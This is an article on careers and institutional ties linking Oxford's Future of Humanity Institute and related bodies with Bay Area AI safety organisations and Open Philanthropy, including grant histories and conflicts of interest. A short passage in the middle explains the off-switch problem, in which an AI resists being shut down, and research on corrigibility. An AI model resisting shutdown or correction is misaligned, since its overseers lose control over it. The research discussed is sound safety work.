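# Careers linking Oxford and the Bay Area in AI safety

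## The institutions at Oxford and in the Bay Area, and what counts as a link between them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. People in Oxford and the Bay Area, more than 5,000 miles apart, did much of the early work. In Oxford, a handful of philosophers came to the subject through a broader interest in humanity's long-term future. Around San Francisco and Berkeley, the work began with one small nonprofit, followed by a foundation, a university centre and several AI companies. People have gone back and forth between the two regions since 2005, at first mostly as visitors and later for jobs.

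The Oxford circle consists of people who hold posts at Oxford institutes or Oxford-based nonprofits that work on the long-term future and existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential). The Bay Area circle consists of people who hold posts at organisations around San Francisco and Berkeley that, with the risks of advanced AI in mind, study it, fund work on it or build it.

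### The organisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, to study big-picture questions about human civilisation. According to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director early on, and its staff peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic. FHI closed in April 2024.

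The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at the University of Oxford in January 2018 and closed in July 2025. Its philosophers and economists, along with some psychologists, studied how a person who wants to do the most good should go about it. The institute's *History of GPI* lists 20 academic workshops and many papers but does not give the number of staff.

Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2011 as an umbrella for two charities, one that encourages giving and one that advises on careers. CEA promotes effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to help others most. It had 66 core staff at the end of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, according to its chief executive in CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

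The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) belongs less clearly to the Oxford circle than the two institutes do. It declines the label "longtermist" in its *CEA press kit*, and most of the money from donors in the movement has gone to global health. But AI safety is one of the movement's main causes, and CEA and FHI ran a joint policy project from 2014 to 2016. From 2021 FHI also shared Trajan House, a converted school building, with GPI and several nonprofits. According to Sandberg, the common lunch room was meant to get people from the different organisations, and their visitors, talking to each other. CEA now runs the building.

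The oldest of the Bay Area organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that making such a system share human values was a serious unsolved problem, and the institute began working on that instead. It took its present name in 2013 and now calls for a halt to AI development. MIRI is small. In December 2024 it listed fourteen staff on its *Our Team* page and noted that its list of researchers was incomplete.

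Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker, grew out of a 2011 collaboration between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the organization took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, became fully independent of GiveWell in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has more than 150 staff around the world and has directed over $8 billion in grants since 2014 across many fields, including AI.

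The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 to work on the technical foundations of safe AI. Open Philanthropy funded the launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, which it describes in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. CHAI's *Our People* page lists ten professors, several of them at other universities, and sixteen staff, researchers and fellows, as well as students.

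The last two institutions are companies, both in San Francisco. OpenAI, best known for ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to build artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to build advanced AI with more attention to safety. Its models are called Claude. Each company employs thousands of people, far more than all the other organisations above combined.

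That difference in size affects how significant any count of careers looks. Ten people leaving FHI for OpenAI would have been a quarter of FHI at its peak, but would hardly be noticeable at OpenAI today. Readers in Oxford and San Francisco could therefore look at the same ten careers and reach opposite conclusions about how closely the two places are linked.

### Four kinds of link

A person can link the Oxford and Bay Area circles by moving for a job, holding posts in both at once, visiting or taking a fellowship, or holding an associate title, which is usually unpaid.

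Relocation is the most demanding kind of link for the person. Someone who leaves a post in Oxford for one in Berkeley brings years of working habits, knowledge of who is good at what, and contacts who will answer an email. The new employer gets all of this full time, while the old one gets much less, because the person no longer attends its meetings and loses touch as former colleagues leave. Colleagues left quickly at FHI, which gave contracts of two or three years. Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30% of the people it hired were offered an extension. Many people therefore left Oxford because their contracts ended, so a move to California is weaker evidence of a special pull from California than it may seem.

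Someone who holds posts at Oxford and in the Bay Area at the same time stays connected to both. They owe work to both employers, hear the news in both places, and can put a question from one group to the other within a day. The weakness of this kind of link is that the person's time is divided. A post of one day a week may amount to a good deal or to very little, and you can seldom tell which from the job title.

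A visit or fellowship can be intense, but it is temporary. At its height, FHI constantly hosted interns, summer fellows and academic visitors, some of whom wrote papers with the staff. Shorter visits are harder to weigh. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop. If attending such an event counted as a link, a single weekend could connect nearly everyone to everyone else, and the links would be uninformative. A visit is weak evidence of a link unless it had a host, a stated period and some joint work.

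An associate title is the easiest of the four to give and to keep. A person can be listed as an associate on a web page for ten years without doing any work, but the title can also go with an important collaboration. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist in San Francisco, was only a research associate of FHI, yet he and Anders Sandberg started the AI Objectives Institute together while, according to Sandberg, putting off a joint paper. Joint papers, joint projects and shared supervision distinguish cases like Eckersley's from empty titles.

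People who link the two circles can be movers, dual affiliates or brokers. A *mover* leaves a post in one circle for a post in the other, like a violinist who quits one town's amateur orchestra to play in a neighbouring town's. A *dual affiliate* has roles in both circles at the same time, like a cellist who plays in both orchestras. A *broker* is a person through whom two groups reach each other when they have few other links. The cellist is also a broker if she is the only one who knows both sets of players, because a conductor who needs a bassoonist from the other orchestra has to ask her and can't find one when she is ill.

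If four more players join both orchestras, the cellist knows exactly as many people as before, but the conductor has others to ask. The orchestras now have a *redundant link*, one that survives the loss of any one person because others also provide it. ("Redundant" is used in the engineering sense of having a spare, not to mean useless.) Whether someone is a broker therefore depends on everyone else's contacts as much as on their own, so it can't be determined from a biography, however many introductions and joint projects it lists.

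### Who counts as being where

A person belongs to the Oxford or Bay Area circle for as long as they hold a post there. A post's location is the main office of the organisation that grants it, unless a public page ties the post to a different office. Titles without a post and places on a degree course do not put anyone in a circle, although they may still be links.

Michael Cohen is clearly a mover. Sandberg names him among the FHI staff whom the UK parliament invited to speak, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists him as a research fellow in Berkeley with an Oxford doctorate, though its entry gives no date for the move. Caroline Jeanmaire went the other way but doesn't count as a mover. She directed CHAI's research partnerships from 2019 to 2021, then began a doctorate at Oxford's school of government, which is outside the university's AI safety circle.

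Google DeepMind is the hardest case to classify. It is a leading AI laboratory whose parent company is based in the Bay Area, and Oxford researchers have worked with it for years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists FHI's technical collaboration with DeepMind among the reasons for a grant. But DeepMind's main office is in London, about an hour from Oxford by train. A researcher who goes there from FHI can keep the same house and friends, and has not joined the Bay Area circle. The rule leaves out some of the closest ties between Oxford and the AI industry, but counting them as Californian would be worse because it would make the two circles look more connected than they are.

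The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a programme inside FHI and grew into the institute's largest team. Its starting date is uncertain, since Sandberg dates the launch to 2017 but GovAI (2025) refers to ten years since its founding. It left the university in 2021 to get away from the philosophy faculty's administrative restrictions. Its staff changed employer but stayed in the Oxford circle, which includes Oxford nonprofits. People who leave GovAI often leave that circle without entering the Bay Area one. The destinations GovAI lists for alumni of its programmes in 2025 include Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute.

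The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* records a permanent office in Berkeley from 2017, in addition to the one in Oxford. Someone with a post at the Berkeley office of the Centre (CEA) counts as part of the Bay Area circle, even if an Oxford charity pays their salary, and a transfer between the offices counts as a move. Where no public page names someone's office, their circle is based on the organisation's main address. By this rule, CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, formerly chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, joined the Oxford circle from the Bay Area. CEA gives a postal address in Oxford for the charity but no place of work for him, so he certainly changed jobs but may not have relocated.

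Remote work requires the same distinction. MIRI's chief financial officer works from Ontario but belongs to the Bay Area circle because he holds a post at a Berkeley organisation. Stuart Armstrong worked on AI safety at FHI from 2011 and for some of that time was also a research associate of MIRI, which lists its associates separately from its staff. He was a dual affiliate of the weak sort, with a post at FHI and a title at MIRI, and had not moved between them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, also has a page for him, which describes his research as taking place at FHI. A count of names on web pages would therefore place him in Oxford, Berkeley and Cambridge.

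Two posts that share a year on a CV may have overlapped, or one may have ended before the other began. If the CV doesn't give months, it is safer to assume that one followed the other. Institutional pages also go out of date. One professor's entry at CHAI still lists her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. An up-to-date CV is usually the better source for when a post began and ended, while an archived page is usually better for what the institution said at the time.

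### Many people or a few

By this rule, do many people connect the Oxford and Bay Area circles, or only a few? If the few best connected had taken other jobs, would the rest have kept the two circles in touch?

There are reasons to expect either answer. Sandberg writes of "a vast bilateral network of interdisciplinary connections" growing up around FHI, which would suggest plenty of spare links, though he was there for most of its history and warns that his account is not unbiased. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funded FHI, thought that a substantial fraction of the institute's most important work was due to Bostrom alone, so it doubted that extra money would produce a proportionate amount of extra work. But that judgement was about research output, and contacts may be spread quite differently, since many people at an institute with one famous author can know someone in Berkeley.

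Shared funding makes it harder to say what counts as a link. Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of CHAI, became FHI's most important funder, and, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry, gave GPI a seed grant of £2 million. A grant ties organisations together and can outlast the employee who argued for it. But if the same foundation funds the posts of many of the people who connect Oxford with Berkeley, the link could survive the loss of any one of them and still fail if the foundation withdrew its funding.

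## Visitors and associates before there were jobs to move between, 2005–2013

For its first six years FHI had almost no jobs to offer anyone in California. Its main funder was James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned philanthropist, whose support Sandberg puts at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or around £200,000 a year. Early on, Bostrom could afford three researchers, and their main subject was the ethics of human enhancement, not AI. The Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013) was also small and had no university backing. So the people who first linked the two mostly did so without changing jobs. They wrote for the same blog, spoke at the same events, took associate titles and co-wrote papers.

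Several of them knew each other before FHI opened. As the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), in the 1990s Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online community of people who hoped to use technology to live much longer and to improve on human biology. Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the engineer Eric Drexler were also members, and Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. The earliest links are therefore hard to credit to either institute, since the same people would probably have kept writing to each other if neither had existed.

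### A blog with Oxford's name on it

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started the group blog Overcoming Bias on 20 November 2006, according to the unofficial *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Its theme was how to correct one's beliefs for wishful thinking, overconfidence and other biases. According to the blog's introduction, FHI brought readers the forum, but neither FHI nor the university endorsed the opinions in it. An early list of 21 contributors included Bostrom, three of his staff, Yudkowsky and a young researcher named Carl Shulman.

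Overcoming Bias carried FHI's name, but its *About* page acknowledges that Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Hanson was an economist in Virginia, and Yudkowsky was a self-taught AI theorist at the Singularity Institute. FHI's own people also used the blog for research. On 1 January 2009 Bostrom posted a proposal for acting under moral uncertainty, in which rival ethical theories get seats in an imaginary parliament according to how likely each is to be true. FHI published a full technical report on the idea twelve years later.

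In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used their shared blog to argue about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single project would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious possibility, while Hanson expected progress to spread across many firms and countries, as it has with most technologies. MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which runs to more than 700 pages and ends without agreement.

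In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and used his old posts as its first content. FHI also sponsored it, though the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* calls its direct contributions minimal. LessWrong probably did more than Overcoming Bias to keep the links between Oxford and the Bay Area from depending on a few people. Would-be contributors to Overcoming Bias had to send Hanson an essay first, but LessWrong was a community forum, where a student in Oxford could argue with someone at the Singularity Institute without knowing Hanson, Bostrom or anyone else who could introduce them.

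Hanson belonged to neither circle. He had worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, south of San Francisco, from 1989 to 1993 and at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1997 to 1999, but his CV, *Robin D. Hanson*, places him in Virginia after that. He was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) by July 2008, when the speakers' biographies for its *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* listed him as one. According to his university biography, he kept the title until FHI closed in 2024. The date of his appointment is unconfirmed.

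Hanson was a research associate of FHI for almost sixteen years while based on another continent, and he took part in some of its work. FHI held a workshop in October 2016 on his book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains. In 2019 he was a co-author, with Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, of a paper on the long-term paths open to civilisation. FHI also gave the title to people much closer to Oxford. LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* page lists Toby Ord, later one of FHI's senior researchers, as a research associate alongside Hanson.

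### Two events in 2008

From 17 to 20 July 2008, FHI hosted a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's business school. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page lists subjects including nuclear terrorism, supernovae, pandemics and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was due to give two talks, one on thinking rationally about the end of the world and one on AI. Hanson's subject was social collapse. The conference also launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, with two chapters by Yudkowsky.

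AI was a minor topic at the conference, and this was part of the attraction for the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, spoke on the same platform as astronomers and nuclear weapons specialists, and the risk he cared about was listed alongside theirs. Sandberg remembers the conference as a milestone in forming an academic community around such risks, and Yudkowsky is the only speaker he names at that point in his history.

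Four months later the travel was from Oxford to California. A notice in the Kurzweil Library's *Global Catastrophic Risks* listed both Bostrom and Yudkowsky as speakers at a one-day meeting in Mountain View on 14 November. Three other small nonprofits organised the meeting, which suggests that the two men belonged to a wider circle of people interested in future technology and did not depend on FHI or the Singularity Institute to bring them together.

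Bostrom and Yudkowsky also co-wrote a chapter, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", for a Cambridge University Press handbook. Sandberg dates the chapter to 2011. It deals partly with the moral status of AI systems, a question FHI returned to in its last years.

### Drexler and Armstrong come to Oxford

By 2010 Bostrom and his colleagues had concluded that human enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks. In 2011 the Oxford Martin School, the university body through which James Martin's gift reached FHI, agreed to a second round of funding for research on the effects of future technology, worth £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. This money supported the new direction and allowed FHI to hire people whose interests overlapped with the Singularity Institute's.

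Eric Drexler, best known for popularising nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011 and stayed until it closed. He had long lived in California, where he co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies. Most of the later moves were in the opposite direction. It is unclear whether his counts as a move between the circles, because his work in California had mainly been on nanotechnology and the date he left his last post there is unconfirmed.

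Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. He used established physics to work out what a machine that nobody can yet build would at least be able to do. At FHI he eventually applied this method to AI. Much early work on AI safety, including most of MIRI's, treated an advanced AI as an agent, a single system that pursues its own goals. Drexler came to Oxford from California, but he did not share this Berkeley view. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that few tasks require such an agent and that companies would find it more natural to build many separate services, each with a limited job.

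FHI published Stuart Armstrong's technical report *Utility Indifference* in 2010, before it hired him in September 2011. The report became the basis of a collaboration with MIRI.

Suppose an AI has an off switch, and expects to achieve 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps running but only 2 if someone presses the switch. It has a reason to stop people from pressing it. Armstrong proposes adding a correction to the AI's goals, here worth 8 units, that applies only when someone presses the switch. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the AI gains nothing by guarding the switch or pressing it itself.

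In 2015 Armstrong and three MIRI researchers, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, examined this remedy in a paper called "Corrigibility". A corrigible AI does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The four found the remedy incomplete, because an AI that is indifferent to the switch has no reason to keep it working or to build one into any new system it creates. None of the proposals they considered met all their requirements. The paper is better evidence of a working link than Armstrong's associate title at MIRI, because researchers in Berkeley took an idea from Oxford, tested it with its author and published the result jointly.

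Contact between the two institutions also became more regular. A December 2012 photograph in Sandberg's history shows FHI and MIRI people discussing future plans over breakfast after a conference in Oxford. By then FHI had hired a second technical researcher on AI safety, Daniel Dewey, who later went to work for a Bay Area grantmaker. In November 2013 MIRI ran a week-long mathematics workshop at FHI, and in May 2016 ten of its people came to Oxford for another week. After a visit like that, perhaps a dozen pairs of people can write to each other directly, so the institutes would still be in contact if any one pair lost touch.

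### Carl Shulman

Shulman, the young contributor to Overcoming Bias, took a philosophy degree at Harvard and studied law at New York University. He worked for a law firm and for Clarium Capital, a hedge fund, before becoming a research fellow at the Singularity Institute. According to his biography at World Transformed, he studied the consequences of different routes to machine intelligence there. The dates of the fellowship are unconfirmed. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists several papers from 2009, including one on arms control and AI, and one for the institute from 2010.

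His next role, in early 2012, was director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, the careers charity under the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to an older copy of the same timeline. This brief job links him to the Oxford circle because the charity's main office was in Oxford, but where he did the work is unconfirmed.

Carl Shulman was both a research associate of FHI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy by February 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Carl Shulman* entry from that month. The only dates for his FHI title, 2012 to 2024, come from an unsigned profile, the AI Prophecy Index's *Carl Shulman*, and are unconfirmed. The end date is plausible because FHI closed in April 2024. It is also unconfirmed whether he still advises Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 2026.

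His publications with Bostrom are easier to date. They wrote about embryo selection in 2014. "Racing to the Precipice", which they published with Armstrong in 2016, is a mathematical model of several teams competing to build AI first. Each team can go faster by taking less care, and has a reason to do so because the winner gets the whole prize. Shulman had been writing about a version of this problem since his 2009 paper on arms control. He and Bostrom published two works on the moral and political standing of digital minds in 2021 and 2022.

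So Shulman worked with FHI's director for at least eight years, though his published biographies do not indicate that he ever took a job at the institute. He had the weakest kind of dual affiliation, as an associate on one side and an adviser on the other, but he may have been better placed than most full-time staff to carry an idea between the two places. Open Philanthropy, to which he was also connected, became FHI's most important funder in 2017 and 2018, but his titles do not show whether he had any part in those grants.

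### Katja Grace

Katja Grace came to the two institutes by a similar route. She and Shulman became co-bloggers at Overcoming Bias in 2012, when Hanson wanted time to write a book. In 2013 MIRI published her technical report on how quickly algorithms had improved in six areas of computing.

She then helped start AI Impacts, a project in Berkeley that collects evidence about how AI is likely to develop. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough counts it among the achievements of FHI's people and writes that Grace began the project that became AI Impacts with Owain Evans, an FHI researcher, and others. But it operated for years as a project of MIRI, so both institutes had some claim to it.

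The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described Grace as one of its research associates in 2016, when she was finishing a survey of AI experts with Evans and others. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. When Grace published the 2023 results in January 2024, her co-authors included Jan Brauner, who had earlier led a widely cited Covid study at FHI. Like Shulman, she had been working with people from Oxford for about eight years, but she had worked with more of them. Her post in 2026 is unconfirmed.

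Hanson, Shulman and Grace show that a person can connect institutes in Oxford and California for years without relocating. Their work at a distance was mostly writing. They are less likely to have taken part in the daily talk that Sandberg considers the heart of FHI. Colleagues there so often drew him into a discussion when he arrived that he failed to reach his own office. An associate could know what Bostrom thought about digital minds but not which of the new researchers were good, and knowing about the researchers is often more useful to someone trying to fill a job.

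### Standing for one side, contributors for the other

The usual account of these years is that the Singularity Institute gained academic standing from FHI and gave FHI the help of people a university would not have hired. Ough supports the first claim, writing that Yudkowsky had until then been outside academia and that writing with Bostrom "symbolised the entrance of his unorthodox ideas" into it.

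An interview from the time suggests that the practical effect was limited. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, questioned Jasen Murray and others from the Singularity Institute. The institute could already point to the 2008 conference and the Oxford book, but Karnofsky (2011) told them that he saw "little in the way of achievements that I'd call 'impressive'" and doubted that they had the right team. These are his own notes, but two people from the institute reviewed and corrected them, so the criticism is unlikely to be a distortion.

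The institute's people also told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, had found none and had become a donor. Karnofsky replied that talking to Tallinn might bring him closer to changing his mind. A successful engineer's opinion seems to have mattered to him at the time at least as much as a link with Oxford. Tallinn also visited FHI occasionally, so he was another person who knew both institutes but worked for neither.

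The second half of the account comes mainly from Sandberg. He writes that members of the philosophy faculty sat on FHI's appointment panels, that candidates had to produce work other academics would recognise, and that the rules made it practically impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background. Yudkowsky, who left school as a teenager and taught himself, would have had no chance. Shulman's biographies mention no doctorate, so his prospects would have been poor.

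Some caution is needed because Sandberg was writing just as the faculty had closed his institute. He also mentions no application from either man, so we can't say that the rules turned them away. The rules were also somewhat flexible, at least for people with doctorates. Sandberg was a neuroscientist who had been working on an exhibition about the brain when the philosophers interviewed him, and Drexler was an engineer.

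Lack of money is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. With three research posts, FHI would have had to turn away nearly everyone, whatever the rules. Even the people it employed could not always work on what they thought important. Sandberg quotes a complaint from those years that the shortage of unrestricted funds forced FHI to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to earn them. An associate with an income from elsewhere did not need those grants and could write about AI.

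The two institutes were also asking some of the same people for money. In September 2011 Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, compared their output in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* to work out which would use his donations better. The Singularity Institute had published nothing like FHI's report on its achievements, so he pieced together its record from its blog. Another LessWrong writer made a similar comparison in December 2013 that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of FHI joined the discussion to answer questions about how much more money FHI could use.

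## From Oxford research to Bay Area grantmaking: Nick Beckstead and others, from 2014

In 2016 FHI and MIRI both began receiving money from Open Philanthropy, a far richer donor than any they had competed for before. Several people who worked on AI there had come from FHI or MIRI. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, is the best documented of them. He left FHI for Open Philanthropy and then examined two of the foundation's grants to FHI.

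### From Rutgers to San Francisco

Beckstead studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota and completed a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in 2013. In his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, he argued that humanity could survive for millions of years or more, so most of the good or harm people can do lies in their effect on distant generations. On this view, even a small improvement in civilisation's course could matter more than a large benefit to people alive today.

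The EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* entry describes Beckstead's dissertation as an important early contribution to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. As a graduate student, before he worked at Oxford, he also co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, an Oxford charity that encourages giving.

Beckstead's job was a research fellowship at FHI. The starting date is unconfirmed, but if he started after finishing his doctorate, he held the fellowship for less than two years. In 2014 he and Toby Ord wrote about existential risk from new technologies for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. That June he published a review of whether people could ever settle other star systems, for the policy project that FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

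Beckstead writes on his *About Me* page that he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 "as an early employee". Some wikis give 2016, which is too late, since Open Philanthropy published an essay of his on global catastrophic risks in August 2015. The foundation was still part of GiveWell when he joined, which may explain some of the confusion. The month of the move is unconfirmed.

Under the definitions used for the two circles, he is one of the early movers between them. His work in California went well beyond the subjects he had studied at FHI. The introduction to *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* credits him with leading the creation of the foundation's grant programmes in scientific research and effective altruism. By 2020 he oversaw a substantial part of its research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, including AI.

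### Two grants to FHI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,620,452 to FHI, then worth just under $2 million. FHI had revenue of about £1 million a year, mostly from unpredictable academic grants, and only about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves. It planned to add £1 million of the grant to those reserves and to hire junior researchers with the rest. With a year's costs in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a grant application.

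Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the grant in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*. Beckstead thought Bostrom a particularly original and insightful thinker, and considered his book *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis yet of the risks from advanced AI. One of Beckstead's main hopes for the grant was that it would increase Bostrom's output. He also found FHI's researchers philosophically sophisticated and broadly knowledgeable, with values close to those of effective altruism.

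The foundation also had doubts. Junior researchers at FHI worked without much guidance from senior ones, and the institute had little experience of policy work. Its limited skill in machine learning and biotechnology could damage its credibility or cause it to miss important points. The write-up gives most of the praise in Beckstead's name and all of these doubts in the foundation's, as "our impression" or "it seems to us". This may only be house style, and Beckstead may have raised all the doubts himself, so the wording does not establish that sceptical colleagues were restraining an enthusiastic former member of FHI.

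Sixteen months later, in July 2018, the foundation recommended a much larger series of awards to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. FHI's final report gives the figure as £13.3 million. Paid in full, the awards would have come to about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's annual revenue in early 2017.

Part of the money depended on FHI finding suitable people to hire. After the last update, in January 2021, the amount committed was $12,250,810, or about 70% of the maximum at around $1.30 to the pound.

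The awards covered AI, biosecurity and what FHI called macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects. The largest parts funded biosecurity researchers, the AI governance team that became GovAI, and a training programme led by the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. An award that Beckstead had examined therefore funded much of the Oxford circle's growth in these years.

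Open Philanthropy also named Beckstead as grant investigator for the 2018 awards, which together were about eight times as large as the 2017 grant. But it published almost none of his reasoning, far less than it had in 2017. Its short write-up, which someone else drafted and he reviewed, contains no list of strengths or doubts.

This has an innocent explanation. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*, the foundation stopped writing in depth about most grants in September 2016, which would make the long 2017 write-up the exception. FHI's staff also reviewed both write-ups before publication, so the recipient had seen even the doubts that were published.

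### What an investigator decides

A grant investigator at Open Philanthropy examines a possible grant and makes the case for it to the people who decide whether to make it. Open Philanthropy's *What “Open” means to us* (2021) divides the process for every grant into investigation, conditional approval, formal approval, and a final stage of evaluation and closing.

The approvers had to agree with the investigator more closely on some grants than on others. Coefficient Giving's 2016 post *Our Grantmaking So Far* sets out the rule for program officers, the staff in charge of a field of giving. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, and Cari Tuna, one of its two main donors, had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only needed to be able to easily imagine supporting a grant if they knew more about it. An officer could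 give away the remaining 10% at their own discretion, after some basic checks.

It is unconfirmed which of these standards Karnofsky and Tuna applied to FHI. The £13.4 million award was very probably too large to have been discretionary. They may have found the argument for it convincing, or they may have trusted Beckstead's judgment in a field they knew less well.

A grant investigator has a good deal of influence even without the final say. He can choose which questions to ask about an institute, whom to consult and how large a grant to propose. The approvers can reject or cut the proposal, but they work mainly from his account. If he overlooks a weakness, they will notice only if they know the institute from another source.

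After Open Philanthropy approved the money, FHI chose its own staff within Oxford's rules, and Beckstead had no formal role in those decisions.

### Judging a former employer

The objection to this arrangement is that Beckstead was judging people he had worked with. Bostrom, whose talent was central to the case for the 2017 grant, had been Beckstead's director, and the money would help to pay Beckstead's former colleagues. Even if he was honest, he could have overrated FHI without noticing, because he knew from experience what its researchers did well and can't have known most other applicants in the same way. Recommending against former colleagues is also unpleasant, and most people would rather find a reason not to.

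Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the foundation's investigators often have strong connections in their fields, and that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities. Investigators must disclose relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants consider these before deciding.

The first part of this reply is persuasive when applied to AI risk in 2017. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about advanced AI. Most people who could judge such work had worked at FHI, written with someone there or visited. Someone with no ties to FHI would have had no personal bias but might have needed months to learn what Beckstead already knew.

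Disclosure is a weaker safeguard. The approvers almost certainly knew that Beckstead had worked at FHI, since the foundation had hired him from there. Disclosure would have reminded them that his judgement might be biased, but they still would not have known by how much, or what a different investigator would have found.

Neither write-up discloses his past at FHI, but this is not evidence of concealment. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, and removed most of the old ones from its website. The 2018 write-up would therefore not normally have had one. The 2017 write-up may have had one that the foundation later deleted, and a copy archived between March and August 2017 could show whether it had one.

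The foundation's later rules allow stronger measures. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was asking investigators to keep a list of possible conflicts, such as prior employers. Its lawyers could require an investigator to inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the case. Whether the same rules applied in 2017 and 2018 is unconfirmed, so they don't establish how the foundation handled Beckstead's conflict.

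An independent review does the most of these measures to meet the objection, because it gives the approvers a second opinion to compare with the first. Open Philanthropy got something close to an independent review of MIRI's work. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, which it found hard to judge on technical quality. An outstanding machine learning researcher then reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

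The review was very positive. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its technical advisers' views, but it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and it recommended a further $3.75 million over three years. Neither FHI write-up mentions an outside review of this kind. FHI arguably had more need of one, since an essay on humanity's long-term strategy is much harder to test than a proof about logical induction.

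The public documents show that Beckstead had worked at FHI and examined both grants, but not whether anyone outside the foundation gave a second opinion or whether a different investigator would have recommended less. The best evidence on both points would be the internal write-ups and the approvers' comments on them, which the foundation has not published.

Bias from old friendships may be a smaller worry than bias from a shared outlook, which conflict-of-interest rules don't cover. Beckstead counted FHI's closeness to effective altruism among its strengths, and he had written his dissertation on the importance of the far future. He would probably have admired the institute even if he had never worked there. If that outlook mattered more than his friendships, the foundation made the important choice when it hired him, and his brief time in Oxford made little difference to the grants.

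### Daniel Dewey and Luke Muehlhauser

If Beckstead had withdrawn from the FHI grants, Daniel Dewey would have been an obvious replacement. Dewey was FHI's second technical researcher on AI safety and later handled grants for such research at Open Philanthropy. He probably moved in 2015, but his dates at both places are unconfirmed.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, moved to the foundation, probably also in 2015. He started as a researcher and later worked on AI governance grants, though the dates of these duties are also unconfirmed. Unlike Dewey, whose new job took him from the Oxford circle to the Bay Area one, Muehlhauser does not count as a mover, because he went from one Bay Area organisation to another.

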